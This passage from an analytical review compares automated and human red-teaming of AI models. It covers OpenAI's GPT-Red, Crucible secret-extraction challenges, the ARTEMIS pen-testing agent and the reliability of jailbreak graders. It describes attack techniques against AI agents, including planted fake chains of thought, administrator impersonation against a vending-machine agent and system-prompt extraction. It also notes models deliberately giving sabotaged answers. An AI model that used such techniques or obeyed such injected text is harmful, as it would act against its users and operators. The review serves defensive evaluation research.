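Both GPT-Red and the contestants could test an attack repeatedly before submitting it, but GPT-Red got more detailed feedback. Its testing tool could return the defender's whole run, comments from model graders, and the probability the defender assigned to each token. Contestants saw the agent's response and the judges' scores.

Token probabilities, like the 1-to-10 rating in the 2025 search program, can reveal progress in an attack that has failed. If a change to the wording raises the chance of the harmful action from 0.1% to 2%, a person trying both versions would almost certainly see two refusals and not learn which was better. A program with access to the probabilities would detect the improvement and keep working on the second version.

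GPT-5.5, the model from which OpenAI made GPT-Red, helps show how much feedback matters. When it wrote a single attack and could not test it on the defender, it did about as well as people. It did much better when it had a tool for testing attacks, even though OpenAI had not trained it as an attacker. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of tests, so its training also helped. That training seems to matter most for difficult targets. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones and then stalled, while GPT-Red broke harder ones too.

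Other research suggests that information from inside the target's run helps attackers. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) had the target model explain why each attack had failed, then passed the explanation to a separate attacker. In one set of tests on GPT-5.1, prompt injections succeeded in 82% of tasks when the target could consult its own earlier reasoning and in 67% when it could not. GPT-Red didn't get such explanations from its targets, so the 15-point difference is not an estimate of GPT-Red's advantage over people.

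The standard for success may have differed as well. Most of the contest's scenarios also required an attack to stay hidden from the user. Even on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to attack, only about 53% of the attacks that caused the harmful action also passed the concealment test. On Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% did. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on an internal copy of the contest, and Wallace and colleagues don't say whether that copy kept the concealment rule. If it didn't, GPT-Red had an easier task than the human red-teamers.

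Outsiders can't easily settle such questions by repeating the test. According to The Next Web's report from the week of the announcement, *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models*, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself because it considers the model too dangerous to share.

The comparison covers only the writing of the attack, which is its most important limit for judging what people add. Before GPT-Red wrote anything, people had designed each scenario, chosen where the attacker could plant text and decided what harmful action to aim for, and the contestants started from the same point. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. They also note that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

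### Whether GPT-Red's attacks were new

OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, the "fake chain of thought". Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The attacker plants text that imitates this reasoning, and the target model treats the planted conclusions as its own. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

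Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red found it, but that other researchers discovered it at around the same time. People in the contest were also using something similar. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the human attacks into strategies, including one they also named "fake chain of thought". It had the highest success rate, at 4.3% over nearly 14,000 uses. Its lead means little, because the next two strategies had rates of 4.1% and 4.0%, but the number of uses shows that the basic idea was already common among human attackers in late 2025.

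It isn't clear who had the idea first. OpenAI doesn't date its discovery, and GPT-Red's versions may have been more elaborate than the human ones. The two success rates aren't comparable, because the 4.3% includes every clumsy attempt on any of the 13 models, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 against an attacker that had specialised in this method. GPT-Red's main achievement here may have been making the idea work reliably, which would still matter to anyone defending a model.

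OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its assigned goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

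The attack worked by making a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator. This is an old trick, and Dziemian and colleagues found more than 111,000 uses of some form of impersonation during the contest. The vending-machine test is therefore better evidence that GPT-Red can transfer an attack from a simulation to a live product than that it can invent one. OpenAI also reports no results for people attacking the same machine.

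### How training reduces the variety of attacks

An attacker with a high success rate can still miss most of a model's weaknesses if its attacks have become alike. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) recorded a small attacker's output throughout its training to study how this happens.

In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 jailbreaks for each of 96 harmful requests. A defender model answered them, and a model grader marked each attack as a success or a failure. Tava compared three versions of the training. In the first, the defender was frozen, so it did not learn. In the second, attacker and defender were co-trained, and the defender learned from the successful attacks. The third was the same as the second, except the attacker learned at half the rate.

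To measure variety, Tava used a model that places similar texts close together and calculated the average distance, d, between attacks written for the same request. The diversity retained after u iterations is

(sum of d over all requests after u iterations) / (sum of d over the same requests before training).

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were at the start, and 0.5 means the average distance has halved.

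| Training | Diversity retained, iteration 12 | Diversity retained, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained defender | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Co-trained defender, attacker at half rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

At iteration 12, co-training appears to have kept the attacker's attempts varied. By iteration 24, however, the co-trained attacker had become nearly as repetitive as the one facing a frozen defender. About 85% of its training attacks now began with the same four words. An attacker that learned at half the rate kept more variety but was less successful.

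Tava traces the narrowing mainly to the reward, which depended only on success. The training method gave each attack a weight by comparing its result with those of the other attacks on the same request:

weight = (result − average result) / standard deviation of the results,

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attacks more likely and the failures less likely. An unusual attack that nearly worked gets the same negative weight as a hopeless one, and a successful attack gets no extra credit for being different.

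In the first iteration, the successful attacks were already more alike than the full set of attacks. New attacks that most resembled an earlier success also worked about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure. An attacker that builds on what worked would therefore drift towards one style even if its opponent never changed.

This evidence is limited. Tava ran each version once, with small open models, and no human checked the grader's verdicts. The frozen and co-trained versions already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2, before the first defender update made their training differ, so chance alone can produce sizeable gaps. The attacks also grew longer during training, which accounts for part of the measured loss of variety. None of the three versions changed the reward, so Tava doesn't claim to have proved that it was the cause.

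Even so, Tava's study gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's solution, which was to use many defenders and let them learn. Tava found that letting a single defender learn only delayed the narrowing. A varied group of defenders may work better, since one method is less likely to beat them all, but Tava didn't test this. OpenAI could also reward the attacker directly for variety, as it did in its 2024 method. Wallace and colleagues describe no such reward for GPT-Red. They report strong diversity in its attacks, but they again base this on reading examples, and they don't publish a measure of variety during training.

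### Whether the trained defences would stop people

The variety of GPT-Red's attacks also affects GPT-5.6, because OpenAI trained the model on them. In the internal copy of the contest, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 fell below 4%. The team also replayed human attacks from the 2025 contest, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. One attack appeared to succeed, but it had been graded incorrectly.

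Neither result shows how well GPT-5.6 would resist people who adapt their attacks to it. The first test used the attacker that the model had been trained to resist. The second used a fixed set of attacks that people had written for older models, and many defences that looked strong against fixed attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study proved weak. In harder tests, which used strong GPT-Red attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test.

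OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red. Gray Swan has also continued its contest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in July and August 2026. It also says that Reflection and other leading developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against production agents. New human attacks on GPT-5.6 in a contest like these would be a better test of what GPT-Red missed than either of OpenAI's two comparisons.

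## Speed and cost: the Crucible challenges and a university network test

Automated attackers can be useful without outperforming people if they find most of the same weaknesses much faster or more cheaply. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 give figures for speed or cost. Only one compared people and machines on the same task under similar conditions, and its target was a computer network, not an AI model.

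### The Crucible challenges

The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user tries to get a language model to reveal a secret string. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked manually. These rates count all of a user's attempts at a challenge together. Only 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

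Users didn't say whether they had automated their attempts, so the researchers had to infer it. They grouped each user's attempts into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. Sessions with over 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 in any one minute, counted as automated, and most sessions with 10 or fewer counted as manual. For the rest, the researchers trained a classifier on features such as the number of attempts and the regularity of their timing. Two language models then reviewed the sessions the classifier marked as suspicious, and a session counted as automated if either model flagged it. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881, so they disagreed on at least 300. Mulla and colleagues think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

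They also counted a user's work on a challenge as automated if any part of it was. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 were hybrids, in which the user had also tried the challenge by hand. Hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated cases. Some of the successes counted as automated therefore depended partly on manual exploration.

### Why skill could explain the gap

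The paper reports that 5.2% of users automated their attacks, though that figure appears to be the share of cases (347 of about 6,600). Either way, automation was rare. The people who chose it probably knew more about language models than the average visitor and were more determined, since they were able and willing to write an attack script.

This difference could produce the whole gap by itself. Suppose skilled users solve 70% of the challenges they try, casual users solve 40%, and automation makes no difference to either group. If only skilled users automate, the automated success rate will be 70%. If skilled users also account for a quarter of the manual cases, the manual success rate will be

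0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 40% = 47.5%.

These invented numbers reproduce the published gap almost exactly, although automation contributes nothing to it.

The labels add to the problem because they depend partly on persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. A visitor who typed three prompts out of curiosity and left would count as a manual failure. There were probably many such visitors, since half of all users made 18 attempts or fewer in total. A better study would randomly assign people to work by hand or with scripts, or compare the same people using both methods on similar challenges.

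Automation probably helps somewhat, because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed and few people would keep trying as long as an automated system can. In a challenge called popcorn, a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table. One automated session failed 613 times before a request with a misspelled table name got the chatbot to print the table's contents.

### Which challenges favoured each side

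Automated users had a higher success rate than manual users on 25 of the 30 challenges. Some of these comparisons involve reasonable numbers of people. On puppeteer3, where the user must make the model produce a particular phrase, about 34 users used automation and succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 52% for manual users.

Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation is best at systematic exploration and pattern matching, while manual work sometimes does better when a challenge needs creative reasoning. One user, for example, needed only 12 attempts to extract a secret by asking the model for a riddle and its full answer. But the challenge results don't support this distinction very well. Two challenges, popcorn and librarian, involve a chatbot connected to a database. Automated users did better on popcorn (50% to 0%), and manual users did better on librarian (41% to 25%). Only about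 four people worked manually on popcorn and about four used automation on librarian, which is too few for either result to show much.

Manual users who succeeded were usually faster than automated ones. The paper puts their advantage at 5.2 times, but its median times, 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones, imply 7.7 times. On whatistheflag4, another challenge about extracting a secret, manual solvers took a median of 3.9 minutes and automated ones 25.8. The researchers point out that nobody writes a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes, so the quick solutions to easy challenges are nearly all manual. The times are also measured from a user's first attempt, so they exclude any time spent writing a script beforehand.

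Later work on the same platform makes people look much slower. *AIRTBench* (2025) had language models attack Crucible's challenges on their own and claims that they solve in minutes what takes people days or weeks. For the challenge called fragile, it reports 2.5 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 195 hours for people. The human figure is probably calendar time. Mulla and colleagues measured calendar time and got an average of 175 hours for the same challenge. By that measure, a user who gave up and came back a week later to solve it would be recorded as taking a week. In their data, users who solved challenges spent a median of 22 minutes.

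The targets in the Crucible study were also weak by current standards, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral. The study predates GPT-Red, so it is a poor guide to what either side would achieve now.

### An AI agent and ten professionals on one network

The clearest published cost comparison comes from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). In penetration testing, an organisation pays people to break into its computer systems and report how they did it. The study used a university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines. The attackers looked for faults in ordinary software and settings, so the results may not carry over to finding faults in an AI model.

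Ten professionals each received $2,000 and could actively work for up to 10 hours. In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, a supervising model hands tasks to other models, several of which can work at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations, one using only GPT-5 and the other a mix of models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 hours counted. The researchers also ran several existing agents, including OpenAI's Codex.

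Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for the technical difficulty of finding and exploiting it. The ranking covered the ten people and the five agent setups that produced findings:

| Tester | Rank of 15 | Reports | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 13 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 11 | 9 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 11 | 6 | $18 |
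| Average professional | – | 7.1 | 6.9 | about $60 |

The $60 is based on the average salary of a penetration tester in the United States, and is much less than these participants received. The agent configuration that beat nine of the ten professionals cost about as much per hour as a person, while the $18-an-hour configuration beat five. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers* (2025) mistakenly credited the $18 agent with beating nine.

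The agents raised false alarms much more often than the professionals did. The professionals submitted 71 reports, and the paper's list of findings contains one false alarm and one duplicate. The mixed-model configuration raised two false alarms in 11 reports. The GPT-5 configuration raised four and submitted one duplicate, even though ARTEMIS was supposed to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a success code. The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at the screen would have noticed.

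ARTEMIS's difficulty with graphical interfaces also caused its most striking miss. Eight of the ten professionals found that anyone could take control of certain Windows machines through a remote-access tool called TinyPilot. ARTEMIS reported some minor misconfigurations in TinyPilot and moved on. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints about this flaw and three others that people had found, it found each one in at least one trial. They conclude that ARTEMIS's main difficulty was recognising where a flaw might be, not exploiting it.

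ARTEMIS's lack of a graphical interface helped it on a server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open the login page. According to Lin and colleagues, the professionals gave up, while both ARTEMIS configurations connected from the command line and broke in. ARTEMIS was also better at following up leads. It launched a new agent for each promising one, whereas one professional noted a directory server that might be worth investigating later and never returned to it.

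Every tester missed many flaws. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws, and the most any one of them found was 13. Most flaws appeared in only one or two people's reports. Adding a second tester, human or machine, might therefore uncover more flaws than replacing one with the other, although the paper doesn't test such combinations.

The ranking is uncertain. Ten people are too few for a reliable statistical comparison, and the test was shorter than a normal penetration test, which lasts one to two weeks. According to an appendix, the team designed the second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how the third-placed finisher worked. If that version was the one that came second, it had already benefited from a person's work on the same network.

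### What the hourly prices leave out

The published prices cover only the fees for using the models. Over the 10 scored hours, these fees come to about $66 per valid finding for the mixed-model configuration and $30 for the GPT-5 one. An average professional at $60 an hour would cost about $87 per valid finding.

But a member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them if they did something dangerous. If that person had also cost $60 an hour, the cost per valid finding would have risen to about $130 for either configuration. The actual monitors were computer science students, who were presumably cheaper, and an organisation that trusted the agent might not watch it so closely. Still, modest supervision is enough to remove the saving. These figures exclude the time staff spent checking the reports.

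### Dreadnode's 674 attacks in three hours

Dreadnode has since built an agent that attacks AI models themselves. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that takes a goal stated in ordinary language, chooses among more than 45 attack methods, runs them and grades the answers. In their demonstration, it used 68 harmful or biased requests to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. They report an attack success rate of 85% and say the agent reduces weeks of work to hours.

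The 85% success rate seems to include refusals. It matches the 573 "findings" the agent recorded from 674 attacks, but the paper classes only 401 attacks as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. That total of 421 equals the number of findings rated medium severity or higher, so the other 152, all of low severity, appear to be refusals. Counting only full jailbreaks gives a success rate of 59.5%. The 401 jailbreaks cover at most 68 different harmful requests, because the agent attacked the same requests in several ways.

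The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that model graders can overestimate severity, and their software lets people correct the verdicts, but they report no human check of these results. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* also points out that Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier systems.

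The claim about weeks and hours lacks a measured human comparison, because Dheekonda and colleagues didn't have experts attack the same model. They acknowledge that a full assessment would take days, and they work for the company that sells the platform. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at finding new chains of exploits and attacking new kinds of system. That is only his opinion, but it runs against his commercial interest.

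The three hours also don't include the time an expert would need to check the findings. At just five minutes each, checking all 573 would take about 48 hours.

### Cost per confirmed new finding

A fairer measure than cost per hour or per attack is the cost of each finding that someone has confirmed and that nobody knew about before:

(cost of the search + reports × hours to check each × hourly wage) / confirmed new findings.

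The person who confirms a finding has to be independent of whoever reported it. In May 2026, an AI model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, found the word amusing because the AI had confirmed them itself (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *curl Removes Bug Bounties*).

In an invented example, an expert works for 40 hours at $100 an hour and submits 10 reports, eight of them real and new. A machine costs $500 to run and submits 100 reports, 20 of them real and new. Excluding the cost of checking the reports, each real, new finding costs $500 from the expert and $25 from the machine.

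If another expert, also paid $100 an hour, takes an hour to check each report, the human search costs ($4,000 + $1,000) / 8 = $625 per finding and the machine search costs ($500 + $10,000) / 20 = $525. Including the checking reduces the machine's savings per finding from 95% to 16%.

The result depends on how long checking takes and how many of the machine's 100 reports turn out to be real and new:

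| Time to check each report | Expert, 8 of 10 | Machine, 40 of 100 | Machine, 20 of 100 | Machine, 10 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $563 | $138 | $275 | $550 |
| 1 hour | $625 | $263 | $525 | $1,050 |
| 2 hours | $750 | $513 | $1,025 | $2,050 |

If 20 in 100 reports are good, the saving disappears once checking takes about 76 minutes per report. If checking takes an hour per report, the saving disappears when 16 or fewer in 100 are good. Making the machine cheaper to run would hardly change this, because almost all of its cost is now people's time.

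Repeated testing can make the ratio worse, since a second run may report the same flaws again and someone has to recognise the duplicates. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents for penetration testing, found that every setup missed many flaws and that with some setups, false alarms could accumulate until repeated testing became impractical.

The curl project shows roughly how long checking takes in practice, again for ordinary software. Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that, as of early July 2025, about 5% of that year's security reports had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. According to CoClaw's summary of his account, each report typically occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, or roughly 30 to 240 hours for each genuine vulnerability. People as well as machines produced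 these reports, so the 5% isn't an error rate for AI.

The ratio can also improve quickly. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April 2026 almost every report involved AI, yet the share of genuine vulnerabilities had risen to 15–16%. If checking times stayed the same, each genuine vulnerability took roughly 10 to 80 hours of checking. But the project was also receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, so handling the extra volume would have used up much of the time saved per vulnerability.

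Checking attacks on AI models is probably cheapest for prompt injections, because a program can often verify them, and most expensive for jailbreaks that need a specialist's judgement.

Cost per finding also counts all findings equally and ignores flaws the tester missed. ARTEMIS would therefore get credit for the minor TinyPilot misconfigurations and no penalty for missing the flaw that gave an attacker control of the machines.

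## Deciding whether a harmful answer is really dangerous

A jailbreak matters only if the answer would help someone do harm, so every attack success rate depends on who or what judges the answers. An AI grader may count an alarming but useless answer as a successful attack, or mark a plain-looking answer as safe when a specialist would recognise it as dangerous.

Researchers have measured false alarms much more thoroughly than missed dangers. Most readers can see that an answer is empty, but only someone who knows the subject may recognize that a dull answer is dangerous. Many of the people who labelled answers for the studies below were not specialists.

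### StrongREJECT and empty answers

By 2024, many papers claimed jailbreak success rates near 100%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) doubted many of these claims in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce a more modest claim, that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4, and got mostly vague or incoherent answers.

They then built a grader, also called StrongREJECT. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and "refused" equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

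(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

The StrongREJECT team tested its rubric on 1,361 answers that four models had given to 60 harmful requests under various jailbreaks. Five workers from the data-labelling company Labelbox rated each answer, and the team treated the median rating as the correct score. On a scale from 0 to 1, a program that searched for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, a GPT-4 grader overstated it by 0.21, and the StrongREJECT rubric overstated it by only 0.01. OpenAI's moderation tool understated the harm by 0.16.

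StrongREJECT's average error is tiny partly because it scored the many harmless answers almost perfectly. Its scores were off by about 0.20 on average for answers that people considered at least somewhat harmful.

Souly and colleagues also found a reason why earlier graders had overstated how well jailbreaks work. Jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. The team applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak because its developers had trained away its safeguards. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. A grader that checks only for refusal will therefore give its highest scores to some of the jailbreaks that lower answer quality the most.

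Souly and colleagues chose requests that anyone with internet access could answer well in under an hour, so they didn't need experts such as chemists to do the labelling. It cost only $2,500, or about 37 cents per judgement. Choosing these requests made the labels more trustworthy, but it also excluded the requests for which expert judgement matters most.

### How bad the "coin flip" is

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model graders do little better than chance when they judge the results of attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues' standard list of harmful behaviours. They kept only the answers a version of StrongREJECT flagged as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of them. Four other graders then judged the same answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where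 guessing would be right 50% of the time, the graders averaged 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another.

The researchers labelled 2,370 of the answers used as the standard, and Labelbox workers labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. They judged whether the model had complied with the request, not whether its answer was accurate, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

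Even by this lenient standard, people seem to have judged most of the answers StrongREJECT flagged to be harmless. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, which must be the wrong way round. If the counts are right, only about 22% of the flagged answers were harmful.

The coin-flip result applies to a difficult selection of answers, because most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, had dropped out before the test began. If a grader sees 1,000 answers, gets 800 obvious refusals right and guesses on the other 200, it will be 90% accurate overall but no better than chance on the ones that matter. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first filter wrongly passed as safe, because the labellers never saw them.

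False alarms distort results most when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if even one answer is flagged as harmful. In one example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it appeared to be the strongest attack but was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. If 22% of flagged answers are really harmful and the errors are independent, ten flagged answers give a 92% chance that at least one is really harmful (1 − 0.78^10).

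Other researchers have tried to reduce false alarms by having several graders vote. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five models from different companies re-examined each apparently successful attack, and it counted only if at least four of them judged the answer harmful. Voting works well if the graders make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders often made the same ones, and on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict. Those graders were older and smaller, so a panel of frontier models may do better. But the red-team study's panel reviewed only apparent successes, so it couldn't catch a harmful answer that the first grader had marked as safe.

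### Newer graders and the successes they miss

Other studies from 2026 report a wide range of error rates. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, found that GPT-4-based graders overestimated attack success by 27% on average, compared with the verdicts of five graduate students in the field. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports more encouraging results from testing six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers, one of 400 and one of 330. The best grader was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels 92% of the time on the first set and 95% on the second.

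Mu's study and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both tested HarmBench's own grader. It was 88% accurate on Mu's first set, but only 45% accurate on one group of answers in the other study and 58% on another. Since the grader was the same, the gap must come from the answers and how people labelled them. A grader's accuracy on one set of answers may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

Mu's second set contains no refusals, and people had labelled 73 of its 330 answers as successful jailbreaks. The published percentages are detailed enough to work out how many errors of each type three of the graders made:

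| Grader | False alarms (257 failed attacks) | Missed failures (73 successes) | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 10 | 6 | 23% |
| StrongREJECT | 15 | 8 | 24% |
| JailbreakBench | 30 | 18 | 26% |

The true success rate was 22%. Even JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict, would have reported nearly that rate, because its false alarms roughly offset the quarter of real successes it missed. That might be acceptable to someone who only wants to rank models, but a developer who wants to fix the dangerous answers would never see 18 of them.

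In a smaller test, the automated grader missed successful attacks more often than it raised false alarms. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a GPT-4 grader with three annotators, described in the paper as experts, on 100 answers. The grader wrongly flagged 4.8% of the failed attacks and missed 13.2% of the successful ones, which works out to three false alarms and five missed attacks.

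In *Say It Differently* (2025), two expert annotators caught subtly unethical answers that GPT-4.1 tended to pass. GPT-4.1 was more reliable when the harmful content was explicit. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4.1 missed such answers, but a grader that responds to alarming language would probably fail in this way.

### Answers that are convincing but wrong

StrongREJECT asks whether an answer is convincing, and a wrong answer can be convincing to anyone who doesn't know the subject. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested graders on 154 such answers. They came from an earlier experiment in which models, faced with a harmful request, could choose to give an answer that looked harmful but contained deliberate errors. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the judging for every method:

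| Grading method | Share of the 154 counted as successes |
|---|---|
| StrongREJECT rubric | 95.5% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| JADES | 79.2% |
| Plain model grader | 57.8% |
| Plain model grader with web search | 57.1% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

SEAV, Wu and colleagues' own method, breaks an answer into steps, checks each step against the web, checks that the order makes sense, and then scores the whole answer.

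JADES agreed with people more than 90% of the time in Mu's study, yet here it accepted nearly four in five answers that were supposed to be wrong. Both results could be true if the people who labelled Mu's answers were also judging how helpful an answer looked, because a grader that closely matches non-specialists can miss the same technical errors they do.

Wu and colleagues didn't check that each answer in this test was wrong. They relied on the model's choice to be dishonest, but a model that tries to sabotage its answer may not succeed, so some of the 42% that SEAV accepted may have been correct. The test also included only answers that were meant to fail, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

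A second test avoids the problem of unverified answers by rearranging the steps in ordinary how-to guides. When Wu and colleagues put the steps in an order that couldn't work, the StrongREJECT rubric changed only 1.5% of its favourable verdicts, while SEAV changed 61%. SEAV changed 9.6% when the new order still worked, so it was responding mostly to the broken logic rather than to the rearrangement itself.

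Whether a wrong answer should count as a success depends on what the test is for. A model that tries to help with an attack and gets it wrong has still broken its rules, and a more capable model might get it right. Wu and colleagues accept this and offer SEAV as an addition to refusal tests. The problem arises when readers take a paper's measure of willingness to help as a measure of danger.

### Judging cyber attacks

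If an automated attacker can pursue any goal, its grader must be able to judge whether each one was met. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model to attack other models when given a goal in ordinary language, such as getting the target to write malware or leak data. On goals it had not seen in training, the best version succeeded 37.8% of the time, up from 20.9% before training.

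Those percentages come from programs that look for particular patterns in the target's answer. Padmakumar and colleagues say they would have preferred human evaluation, but that judging whether these unfamiliar violations were really harmful takes specialised expertise. They acknowledge that their programs can miss answers that achieve the goal in an unexpected way and can count unfamiliar styles of refusal as successes.

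For some goals, the process that generated the attack instructions changed the goal so much that the attacker was no longer trying to cause what the grading program checked for. The measured success rate for those goals was therefore zero, and a reader who saw only that number might have concluded that the target was safe.

Scale AI uses both experts and a model grader. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that the company scores what the user asked for separately from how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Graders judge the request before reading the answer, because a harmless answer makes the request look innocent. They then judge the answer by how much work it leaves undone. Someone who gets only a description of an attack must still write the code, while someone who gets a working program may need only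 a target.

The two scores together determine how serious the finding is. If a user asks for a tool to scan their own code for weaknesses and the model builds one that works, Scale AI rates the finding medium severity, but it rates the same tool critical if the user named a victim. Graders also read the whole conversation, because an attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless.

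Scale AI used a language model to judge answers to 1,849 single prompts, looking for those that were offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The most permissive of the six models tested gave such answers to 44% of the prompts, and the two best gave them to under 1%. For coding agents, which write and run software, the company instead recommends having cyber experts judge whether what the agent built is dangerous. Scale AI sells this service, so it has a reason to present experts as necessary. Still, the division of labour is sensible. A language model can tell that a reply contains specific instructions, but deciding whether software would threaten a real network requires knowing how such networks are defended.

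### The 2026 laboratory trial

A cybersecurity expert can test code a model has written by running it in a safe environment. But a biologist reading a model's instructions can judge only whether they are correct and complete, not whether a beginner could carry them out, because laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. Both are hard to learn from text.

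Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The companies' safety filters were turned off, so refusals probably didn't hold people back much.

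Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with these success rates would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have hindered people modestly or helped them substantially. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural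 steps the researchers tracked.

Written tests from the same period suggested a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5, which is still above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and participants differed. The only written test on which models didn't help was the one that asked for long answers about virology. People scored 0.58 on it without models and 0.53 with them.

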